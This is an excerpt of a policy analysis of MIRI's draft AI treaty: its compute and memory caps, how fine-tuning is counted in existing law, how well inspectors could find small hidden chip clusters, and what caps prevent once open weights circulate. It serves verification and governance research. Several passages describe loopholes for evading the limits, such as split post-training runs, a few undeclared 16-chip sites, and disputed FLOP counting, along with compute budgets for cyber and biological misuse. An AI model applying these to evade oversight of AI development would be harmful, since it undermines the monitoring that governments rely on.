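| 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors approve and monitor the run | 7.3 days | 24 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training is illegal | 73 days | 8 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | All training is illegal | 730 days | 6.7 years |

Scher and colleagues also get 7.3 days and two years. They assume that the chips use 8-bit precision, at which an H100 is twice as fast, and run at half of their peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer could not halve a run's official total by using lower precision.

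They argue that people with undeclared chips could reach the monitoring threshold but would find it impractical to reach the 10^24 ban. That is fair for a new model, since few people would wait two years for a model that would be outdated by the time it was finished. But the argument is much weaker for the post-training ban, which an undeclared site could cross in two and a half months at best, or eight months at a more ordinary speed. A patient group could wait that long, and although its run would be illegal, no inspector would be at the site to see it.

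The post-training limit also applies to each run. The definitions do not say whether to add up successive runs on the same weights, so someone could stop just short of 10^23 FLOP, save the weights and start another run from them. Negotiators could easily change the definitions to count these runs together, but the change would have little effect on training done on undeclared chips.

### Why the numbers are so low

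MIRI explained its choice of thresholds in a LessWrong post. It would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it is trained, and by then it may be too late. Nobody knows how much computation training a superintelligence would take either. Developers can predict from small runs how much a larger run will reduce a model's errors in predicting text, but those predictions assume the algorithms and data stay the same, and they don't translate easily into predictions of dangerous abilities. MIRI admits that its 10^24 FLOP threshold is a gamble. It chose a figure slightly below the computation used to train some strong 2025 models, such as DeepSeek R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24), and estimated that a run of that size would cost around a million dollars.

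The figure is also set low to allow for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and MIRI suspects that the recent rate is faster. At threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would produce what 9 × 10^24 FLOP produces today. For this reason, the draft also restricts research on AI algorithms, probably its most controversial provision.

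One reader of the post pointed out that the thresholds are far below anything in existing law and could look extreme to officials. Another thought that an agreement should start from what governments can enforce. This reader thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to train a superintelligence, in which case one H100 could do the training in little more than a day and no limit on chips would help. MIRI's post gives ease of monitoring little weight and says that a limit of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Scher and colleagues still say that the treaty might need to lower the cap to eight.

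Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change the FLOP limits or the cap immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto in the council.

### Why the draft limits post-training separately

According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many were public. A treaty signed later could not stop people from using those models. Scher and colleagues think it could still stop large modifications to them, so they propose a lower compute limit for training that starts from an existing model than for training from scratch.

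The draft treaty counts all training of a model created before the treaty as post-training, even if it is more of the same text prediction that the developer used in pretraining. Otherwise, someone could download the largest Llama 3 model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and legally add almost 10^24 more. The result could be much more capable than anything the treaty lets people build from scratch.

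Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, since the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships to comply. The comparison holds for the limit but not for model weights already released, because governments owned the ships they scrapped, but nobody can delete every copy of weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

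The 10^23 FLOP limit would prohibit the kind of post-training that leading developers now do. DeepSeek made R1-Zero from V3 with about a fifth of the base model's computation, or roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the limit. If the chips ran at 30 percent of peak speed, the extra reinforcement learning on the largest Olmo 3 model used about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly over the limit. Reflection AI's reinforcement learning for Beam used at least 70 times the limit.

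Smaller projects would not even have to report. The larger of the two Cantonese models described earlier took 1,256 chip-hours of reinforcement learning. Even at full speed, that is 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the reporting threshold. The cyber experiment by Wei and colleagues used 8 H100-hours, which is at most 3 × 10^19 FLOP, hundreds of times below the threshold.

The draft does not make entirely clear which computation counts towards the limit in reinforcement learning. It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and lists reinforcement learning as an example. But the model spends much of such a run generating attempts, which does not change its parameters. A developer could claim that only the parameter updates count, and might then fit a much larger run under the limit. A treaty would need to settle this, ideally by counting both the attempts and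 the updates.

The draft does not restrict smaller modifications because Scher and colleagues did not consider the models of mid-2025 dangerous enough to need control over their everyday use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how that could change. Barnett, who also works at MIRI and co-wrote the draft, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could directly cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to develop a system that would, or be modified to do either. A published model might therefore qualify if a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning could make it dangerous. Even the small clusters that can run the model would then need monitoring under the draft, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult. Open models have improved a great deal since Scher and colleagues made their judgement, so it needs rechecking before anyone relies on it.

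### The memory limit added in April 2026

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a weakness in the original cap. Someone could secretly buy thousands of chips, spread them over many small sites that each stay under 16 H100-equivalents, and train one model across all of them over the internet. Each site would work on a different share of the data and periodically exchange results with the others. The draft already prohibited this, since it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but the ban would be hard to enforce. Inspectors who found a single site would see only a small set of chips that looked legal, and the owner could deny any connection to the rest.

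The post announces that a cluster is now also covered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the combined memory of 16 H100s.

In the simplest kind of distributed training, every site holds a complete copy of the model. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes can train a model with about 80 billion weights. Training a larger model requires either splitting each copy between sites, which means sending much more data over slow connections, or using methods that need less memory.

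The memory limit doesn't affect a site with 16 H100s, but it does restrict the number of chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. The original cap would have allowed a site about 50 of Nvidia's older A100s, because each is about a third as fast as an H100. With 80 gigabytes each, those 50 chips would have held 4,000 gigabytes, enough to train a model with 250 billion weights in the ordinary way. The new limit allows 16 A100s.

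MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. The exact multiples are uncertain because the estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates results from published experiments to scales nobody has tried. It is more certain that the change makes secret training harder, because more sites need more staff and leave more evidence.

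The memory limit does little to stop people from running or adapting a finished model. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around 1 terabyte, which is within the limit, and concludes that a dangerous model would very likely run on an unmonitored cluster if someone released it. Even Mistral Large 4 would fit at 8 bits per weight, and 4 bits would leave enough room for low-rank fine-tuning.

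That could change if models keep growing. The smallest model Alibaba plans, with 5 trillion weights, would need 2,500 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight, about twice the limit. An undeclared site could then run the model only by shrinking it further, which would reduce its quality somewhat, or by keeping part of it in ordinary memory, which is much slower and which the limit does not cover. Developers will probably keep publishing smaller versions too.

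### Three runs against the limits

The next table compares three training runs with MIRI's limits, including the memory limit. The first is a small fine-tune of a 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens. The second is a million dollars' worth of reinforcement learning, applied to gpt-oss-120b as in OpenAI's study. The third trains a new base model the size of DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion weights.

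| | Small fine-tune | Million-dollar reinforcement learning | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 4.2 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Memory to train every weight | 1,120 GB | 1,900 GB | 10,700 GB |
| Memory with low-rank training at 4 bits | 43 GB | About 60 GB for the weights, plus working space | Not suitable |
| Time on 16 H100s at full speed | 4.4 minutes | 10 months | 6 years |
| Time on 16 H100s at 30 percent | 15 minutes | Almost 3 years | 20 years |
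| Needs approval (above 10^22)? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Banned? | No | Yes, above 10^23 for post-training | Yes, above 10^24 |
| Too much memory for an undeclared site? | No | Only if it trains every weight | Yes |

The small fine-tune is well below every limit. Its total compute is about 1/2,400 of the reporting threshold, and it stays within the memory limit even if it trains every weight. If the facility cap were lowered to eight H100s, the run would take nine minutes at full speed instead of four and a half. All the narrow projects in earlier sections that cost a few thousand dollars would also comply, unless they ran at an implausibly high share of peak speed.

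The million-dollar run would exceed the post-training limit by a factor of four. On one undeclared site with 16 H100s, it would take almost three years, a long time to wait for an improved version of an old model. A hundred H100s would finish in about five and a half months, but a site that size has to be registered, and inspectors would see the run. The attacker could instead use seven undeclared sites with 16 H100s each. Reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites than pretraining, because different machines can write attempts separately and send back only the text and the scores. The memory limit would not prevent this, since gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100. Seven sites is also far fewer than the tens of thousands that MIRI expects a secret frontier-scale training run to need.

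An attacker could comply with the treaty by using a smaller run. At 30 percent of peak and $2.50 an hour, 10^22 FLOP costs about $23,000, and the treaty would not require anyone to report a smaller run. A run just under the post-training ban would cost about $230,000. MIRI's limit would rule out only the upper part of the budget that OpenAI imagined for its attacker. Judging by OpenAI's cyber results with gpt-oss, the extra spending may not have helped the attacker much.

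The new base model exceeds all of MIRI's limits, but none of the three runs reaches 10^25 FLOP, the lowest limit on total training compute in the other three drafts. Under Miotti's and Aguirre's drafts, the base model's developer would still need a licence for a site as large as the one DeepSeek used, where 2,048 chips could perform about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A slower run on a smaller site would not need one. Miotti's licence for changes that increase capability might cover the other two runs, if the people doing them applied for it.

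### How existing law counts fine-tuning

The laws now in force require documents and reports but do not cap training. They have to specify when a person who modifies a model becomes responsible for the modified version.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was made. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification. If they can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

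Hardly any outsider would reach that threshold. For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the original training compute is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what the million-dollar attacker could afford. Even if another company had done the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek V3 into R1-Zero, it would have fallen short, at about a fifth of the original compute. The threshold also rises with the size of the original model. For the largest Llama 3 model it is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the total at which the law presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. The rule makes sense as a way to keep small companies from having to document a model they only adjusted, but it was not designed to catch malicious fine-tuning. Someone who adapts a model in private for their own use is not placing it on the European market anyway.

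California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company therefore can't avoid the law by pretraining just under the threshold and doing the rest afterwards. But the law's duties apply only to people who have used, or intend to use, that much computation, so someone who downloads a covered model and fine-tunes it with little compute is exempt. The law has no separate threshold for fine-tuning like the one in the vetoed SB 1047. It also appears to miss nearly all of today's open models, since the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

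President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same 10^26 figure for general models until President Trump revoked it. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the reporting threshold was 10^23 FLOP. This happens to match MIRI's post-training limit, but it would not have covered a general language model fine-tuned on biology texts. The order also required reporting of computing clusters that had fast internal links and could perform 10^20 FLOP per second. That is about 101,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times the number that MIRI would leave unmonitored. The reporting provision did not specify how to count fine-tuning by someone other than the original developer.

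## Finding clusters small enough for fine-tuning

A small fine-tune of a 70-billion-weight model takes about 15 minutes on the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, and it can run on a single H100. Negotiators could lower the cap to eight chips or even one, but inspectors would have to find the machines above the new limit. Public evidence suggests that they could find most very large data centres, but that their chances drop sharply for sites still much larger than a server room.

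### Why hidden chips are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must monitor any set of chips large enough to break an agreement. This gives inspectors three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that are elsewhere. For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether the available methods still work as the forbidden cluster gets smaller.

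Supervising known chips gets more expensive as the limit falls, but it stays possible. Inspectors can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work. If they still have doubts, they can cut the power to the whole building.

Tracking new chips also works fairly well for small clusters, because few companies make the chips and inspectors can follow each one from the factory to the building where it is installed. Stealing eight chips in transit is easier than stealing thousands, and a low enough limit might one day make a secret chip factory worth building. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

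As clusters get smaller, finding hidden chips is the first step to fail, because small sites give off weaker signals and resemble many more ordinary buildings. If chip tracking works, inspectors need to search only once, when the agreement starts, but any chips they miss could stay hidden for years.

The limit would probably also have to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one chip after three.

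Koopmanschap and Barten looked only at technical feasibility, leaving out legal objections and disputes over sovereignty. They also considered only specialised AI chips and not gaming graphics cards, although a good gaming card has enough memory for some low-rank fine-tuning. Their conclusions about small clusters are therefore probably too optimistic.

### What a site looks like from outside

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment is the easiest thing to spot from above. The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's findings for three sizes of site.

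| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very few buildings of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building |

The largest of these sites would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside a building that small would be unusual. The smallest site would fit in a 12-metre shipping container, and 43 percent of American commercial buildings have the kind of air conditioning it would use.

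The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts rests on one piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

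Data centres above the 10-megawatt line can also be hard to spot. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Chips' computing per watt is improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so after two years a 10-megawatt site could hold about two and a half times as much computing power and look the same from orbit.

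Electricity records offer a second way to search, since data centres draw power steadily day and night while most businesses don't. By one estimate, there are 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. The larger figure covers only known data centres, and a 100-kilowatt site's demand could blend in with that of millions of commercial customers in the United States alone. The search also needs power companies to cooperate, and it fails if the owner generates electricity on site.

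All these estimates assume nobody is trying to hide a cluster. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### How many chips the public trackers have found

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That percentage is out of date and refers to a different total. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which counted about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites, out of roughly 15 million delivered by then. The 20.2 million and 15 million totals are both in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.

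*Largest AI Data Center* shows that Epoch AI's coverage had already reached 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 26 percent, by the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists 86 sites covering 44 percent by September. The latest estimate, for 3 December 2026, is 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79. A private research group that relies mostly on public sources has therefore located nearly half of the world's AI computing power, so the original 15 percent made large sites seem much harder to find than they are.

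This progress is weak evidence that small sites can be found. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, an average of about 157 megawatts each. That average is more than 15 times the size at which Clymer's program began to fail. Epoch AI says it misses many sites below 100 megawatts. It usually starts with a news story, company announcement or rumour that names a town or county, then looks for the building. It rarely finds a site by scanning the map. For example, it found Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, after The New York Times had reported on them. This method would miss a company that bought two servers, because newspapers don't report purchases that small.

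Koopmanschap and Barten's paper also considers how many chips have no known owner. Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company, which left 4.5 million. Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as a single group, own about 1.1 million of these. The remaining 3.4 million are in a category called "Other", which includes smaller owners that Epoch AI does know, such as Tesla. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think the number with no known owner is closer to a million, which would still be enough to equip 62,500 sites with 16 chips each.

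The totals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also omit Nvidia chips sold before 2022 and chips from smaller designers. Older chips hardly matter for frontier training, but eight A100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020, were enough to fine-tune Alpaca in three hours.

The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so older chips are quickly becoming a smaller share of the total. Scher and colleagues argue that hidden chips will still matter, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. This is especially true of fine-tuning, which needs only a few chips.

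### A machine of 8 or 16 chips

An eight-chip H100 server is about 36 centimetres high and fits in a standard equipment rack. It draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server, which is roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Two servers draw about 21 kilowatts, around one five-hundredth of the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Renting them costs about 32 dollars an hour at the price used in the earlier examples.

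Thousands of organisations have good reasons to own a machine like this. University departments, hospitals, banks and start-ups use such machines to train small models, or to run open models without sending private data to another company.

No public count of these machines seems to exist. If 1 percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents were in separate eight-chip servers, there would be about 25,000 such servers, but the true share could easily be several times higher or lower.

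Many more people rent chips than own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and four of them rent part of it to customers. Someone who rents eight chips for an afternoon is using a large, well-known data centre that inspectors could easily find. A limit on small private machines would not affect this customer.

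The one real advantage of a lower cap is that it would help inspectors recognize violations. If every owner of eight chips had to register, an unregistered eight-chip server would be evidence of a violation, which it would not be under a cap of 16. But inspectors would still need a reason to enter the building that housed it.

### Records, informants and inspections

Once physical signals are too weak, investigators depend on paperwork and people.

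Sales records are the most obvious place to start, since AI chips are expensive and come from few suppliers. But manufacturers often sell to companies that assemble servers and resell them, and the records may not show who owns the chips after that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the problem, because it could count only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

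American export controls already give officials a strong reason to watch server sales. If billions of dollars' worth of servers can get past the controls, a single server bought for $250,000, perhaps second-hand, has a good chance of doing so too. A treaty that tracked every new chip from the factory would make later sales much easier to monitor, but it would not help with chips that had already been sold.

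Cloud providers can check who their customers are, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include such checks. These checks give investigators a name and a payment record but don't show what a job is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that measurements such as power draw may distinguish training a model from running one. A provider could perhaps see that a customer was training something, but fine-tuning on chemistry textbooks would look the same as fine-tuning on weapons research.

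Whistleblowers are probably the best defence against large secret projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including spies, accidental leaks and interviews, as highly feasible and available within a year. These sources are more useful when more people know the secret, so they are less likely to expose a single server that one person can run than a 10,000-chip site that needs builders, electricians and technicians.

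Challenge inspections, in which one party to a treaty demands to see a particular site, work best when other evidence has narrowed the search. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining them with satellite or aerial images, including infrared ones, and checking that data centres have no hidden rooms. It notes that these methods would struggle with well-hidden sites and with training spread over many small clusters. Random inspections are hardly practical for finding small clusters either. Visiting 30,000 data centres at ten a day would take more than eight years, and those sites are all at least six times as large as one with 16 H100s.

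### MIRI's reply and its limits

MIRI argues that nobody is likely to keep a frontier-scale training run secret by spreading it over small undeclared sites. The run would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one for setup and maintenance. Parties to the treaty would locate most existing chips at the start, leaving few to hide. The treaty would also protect and reward people who reported secret operations. A single inspection might expose the rest of the network, although MIRI concedes that the operator could make this harder by disguising the traffic between sites.

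The argument is a good one for large runs. Suppose each site has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure during the project, independently of the others. With 20,000 sites, the chance that inspectors find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86 percent

The real chances are unknown, and a careful state might keep them lower, but the number of sites works strongly against the operator.

Someone adapting a published model needs few sites, so exposure is unlikely. With one site, the chance of exposure in this example is 0.01 percent. Even the million-dollar reinforcement learning run, which MIRI's draft treaty would ban, needs only about seven undeclared sites to finish within half a year, which raises the chance to about 0.07 percent. A few friends who trust one another could own all seven, and the treaty would have almost no way of discovering the run unless one of them talked.

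Chip consolidation doesn't help much with finding these clusters either. Even if a country located 99.9 percent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 20,000 would remain unaccounted for, enough for 1,250 sites with 16 H100s each. Those chips would be far too few for a secret frontier project spread over tens of thousands of sites, but plenty for fine-tuning.

Small fine-tunes are even harder to find because MIRI's draft allows the machines they run on and doesn't require anyone to report the runs. The work takes minutes or hours, so inspectors would have to be watching at the right moment, and even then they would see a lawful server doing routine work. Stopping it would take continuous supervision of every small machine, and eventually of ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that it would be wrong to try.

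## What facility caps still prevent once capable weights circulate

Inspectors would probably miss most machines of eight or sixteen chips, but people can do more with a published model than fine-tune it on one server. They can train a stronger base model to replace it, put it through large-scale reinforcement learning, run thousands of copies at once, or adapt and run a single copy. MIRI's draft treaty would leave up to 16 H100s at a site unsupervised. If governments adopted that cap and inspectors found every larger site, which is optimistic, it would seriously hinder some of these activities and would not hinder others at all.

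### Training a stronger base model

Facility caps are most effective at preventing the training of new base models, and the spread of existing weights barely changes this. A pretraining run the size of DeepSeek V3's would take about 20 years on 16 H100s at a realistic speed. Someone who downloads V3 gets the benefit of that run but still has no practical way to do another on that hardware.

Small, specialised models are an exception. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. But they note that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Sixteen H100s running at 30 percent of their peak speed could do that much computation in six hours. Pilz and colleagues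 warn that similar tools could play a crucial part in developing biological weapons. A cap that lets a university department own two servers would not prevent the training of such a tool.

### Reinforcement learning on a large scale

A cap also obstructs large-scale reinforcement learning on a downloaded model, but less reliably. Reflection AI's reinforcement learning for Beam took about 7 million chip-hours. That much computation would take 50 years at one site with 16 chips, or six months across 100 such sites. Both would take longer with H100s, because Reflection used faster chips.

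Slow links between the 100 sites would hamper reinforcement learning much less than pretraining. At 2025 prices, 1,600 H100s would cost around 50 million dollars, which a government or a large company could afford but a small group could not. Most outsiders would also gain little from the training, judging by how little OpenAI's extra training improved gpt-oss in cyber offence.

That might change if developers use inference, the computation a model does while answering, to improve the model itself, an approach the philosopher Toby Ord describes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. DeepMind started with a model that guessed good moves without searching ahead, and had it play 25,000 games against itself while searching through many possible continuations before each move. The search made the play stronger but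 took much more computation. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the stronger play without searching, and repeated the cycle with the improved model.

A language model would need a reliable way to tell good results from bad ones. In Go, the rules determine who won. Cyber offence is a natural candidate because a program can usually test whether an exploit works, but checking advice on growing a virus requires a laboratory.

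The cycle uses a lot of inference, which is getting cheaper. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a MIRI fellowship, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year. He could not tell from public data whether developers already use this cycle to train models. If it works well for language models, someone with a few dozen chips might improve a published model more than the results so far suggest.

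### Running very many copies at once

Some cyber attackers would want far more computing power than running one copy of a model requires. In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues, researchers from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe an AI cyber agent that outperforms its underlying model partly because it can scan widely and test many exploits. The number of chips an attacker has limits how much scanning and testing they can do.

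Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion weights for each token, so writing one token takes about 10^11 operations. An H100 running at 10 percent of its peak speed, which is plausible for generating text, would write about 950 tokens a second. In the table, each agent is assumed to write 50 tokens a second, and an attack takes either 1 million or 100 million tokens.

| H100s | Agents working at once | Attacks per day, 1 million tokens each | Attacks per day, 100 million tokens each |
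|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 300 | 1,300 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 19,000 | 82,000 | 820 |
| 10,000 | 190,000 | 820,000 | 8,200 |

These figures are generous, because agents also read a lot of text and need memory for what they have read. A site at the cap could run perhaps a few hundred agents, which is plenty for attacking a handful of chosen organisations. The cap hinders mass campaigns much more than targeted ones, because such a site would struggle to carry out long attacks on thousands of companies before they could react.

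A facility cap only limits an attacker's computing power outside supervised data centres. MIRI's draft lets owners keep running existing models in declared facilities, so an attacker could rent chips there or hijack someone else's account. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. Some attackers also don't need their own copy of a model. According to Goemans and colleagues, a Chinese state-sponsored group built complex attack software around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025.

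Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies with the most computing power could run many more copies of their models for defence than a poorer attacker could run for offence, even if the attacker's model is nearly as good. A cap on unsupervised chips would increase that advantage if cloud providers managed to keep attackers out, because companies in supervised data centres could still use all their chips.

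### Adapting or running one copy

Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only one running copy of a model, because the laboratory work takes weeks or months and a person can use only so much advice. A hundred 5,000-token answers a day, more than most people could read carefully, would come to 500,000 tokens. One H100 running a 70-billion-weight model for a single user could write them in about three hours. A small fine-tuning run beforehand would take a few hours more.

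More computation might help with some parts of the work, such as comparing many possible designs, but repeated attempts did not help gpt-oss in OpenAI's biology tests. A facility cap does not affect the attacker's materials, equipment or practical skill, and the attacker is much more likely to run short of these than of chips.

The split between cyber and biology isn't strict. A ransomware gang targeting one particular hospital might also need only one copy of the model, especially if it can look for flaws in its own copy of the hospital's software.

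### Agreeing the cap before or after release

A facility cap can still protect against someone with a single copy of a model's weights if governments agree on it early enough. Before anyone has published weights that fine-tuning with little compute could make dangerous, a cap can prevent open developers from training such a model, so people can only adapt weaker ones. Once such weights are published, thousands of copies exist, and the cap can only prevent the training of more dangerous models.

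Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because, once a trained model could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures.

Estimates from 2026 put open models roughly four to seven months behind closed ones, which might leave little time to act. If a company discovered in January that its newest closed model would, without its refusals, give real help to someone making a biological weapon, open developers would probably publish a comparable model between May and August. MIRI's draft treaty gives countries 120 days to move their chips into supervised sites, so even if it took effect on the day of the discovery, they would not finish until May. A comparable model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card might follow within a year or so of the discovery.

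Treaties take much longer than that to negotiate, so governments would have to agree on a cap before they had the evidence most likely to persuade them. This is a big political weakness of the early cap, because officials would be asking companies and other states to accept large costs based on a forecast, and forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too high or too low.

Acting late still has some value because some models are more dangerous than others. A model that speeds up a trained virologist's work is bad, but one that can guide a beginner through the whole process would be much worse, and governments might still prevent it even if they fail to prevent the first.

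### How fast the compute requirement falls

Even a cap agreed in time gets weaker, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues assume, the time for the requirement to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP is

log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

MIRI's draft bans training above the first of these figures and requires no report below the second. If the limits stayed the same, then after a little over four years the owner of 16 H100s could legally train a model as capable as the least capable one the treaty was meant to ban. The run would take a few weeks at most and would not have to be reported.

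The table shows how long the compute needed for runs of different sizes would take to fall to 10^22 FLOP if it fell threefold a year, and if it fell at a faster, illustrative rate.

| Size of the run today | At 3 times less a year | At 10 times less a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek V3) | 5.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 × 10^25 (the largest Chinese runs) | 6.9 years | 3.3 years |

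MIRI suspects that the current rate is faster than threefold a year. Pilz and colleagues report a similar rate for an earlier period. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from over 1,000 dollars in 2017 to 5 dollars in 2021, or almost fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper chips.

The much faster recent estimates are for the price of running models, which also reflects cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between sellers. If the compute needed for training also fell 73-fold a year, the drop from 10^24 to 10^22 would take 13 months. Ruiloba Portilla also got declines ranging from 27-fold to 32,000-fold a year with other ways of averaging, though one outlier distorted the highest. His figures are good evidence that capable models are quickly getting cheaper to use, but weak evidence about training.

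Steady trends would give governments time to lower the limits, but Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that might come with little warning.

Pilz and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same trend. They distinguish an access effect, which lets more people train a model of a given ability, from a performance effect, which lets everyone train a better model for the same money. Developers with the most computing power also benefit from better algorithms, so they should reach each new capability first. They can then warn others and build defences before the capability spreads, during what Pilz and colleagues call the critical period. On this view,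 oversight of the largest computing clusters addresses the most severe risks, at least for a time.

If the law holds the largest developers to a fixed amount of computation, smaller ones can catch up until everyone is at the limit. New capabilities would arrive later, but the critical period before smaller developers match each one might be shorter. MIRI's draft avoids much of this problem by trying to stop progress altogether. Looser caps, such as Aguirre's, are more exposed to it.

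Pilz and colleagues' basic model also assumes that people can only use models they train themselves. The paper drops this assumption when it discusses published weights, which spread a capability immediately and irreversibly. The access effect takes years to bring a frontier model within a small group's budget, but releasing the weights does so in one day.

### MIRI's case for restricting research

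The draft treaty restricts research because a limit on computation alone would let AI keep improving through better algorithms. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, and say they are not excited about it. Their draft covers:

- better ways to train general-purpose models, if these would greatly increase ability or cut the computation needed
- ways to train across scattered machines and so avoid supervised sites
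- more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make them.

It leaves people free to develop AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease or designing drugs, if the work doesn't advance general ability.

Scher and colleagues are particularly worried about discoveries that make better use of fine-tuning or inference. Anyone could apply such a discovery to weights they had already downloaded, so a harmless published model could become dangerous without anyone breaking the cap. The restriction is the only part of the draft that directly addresses this risk.

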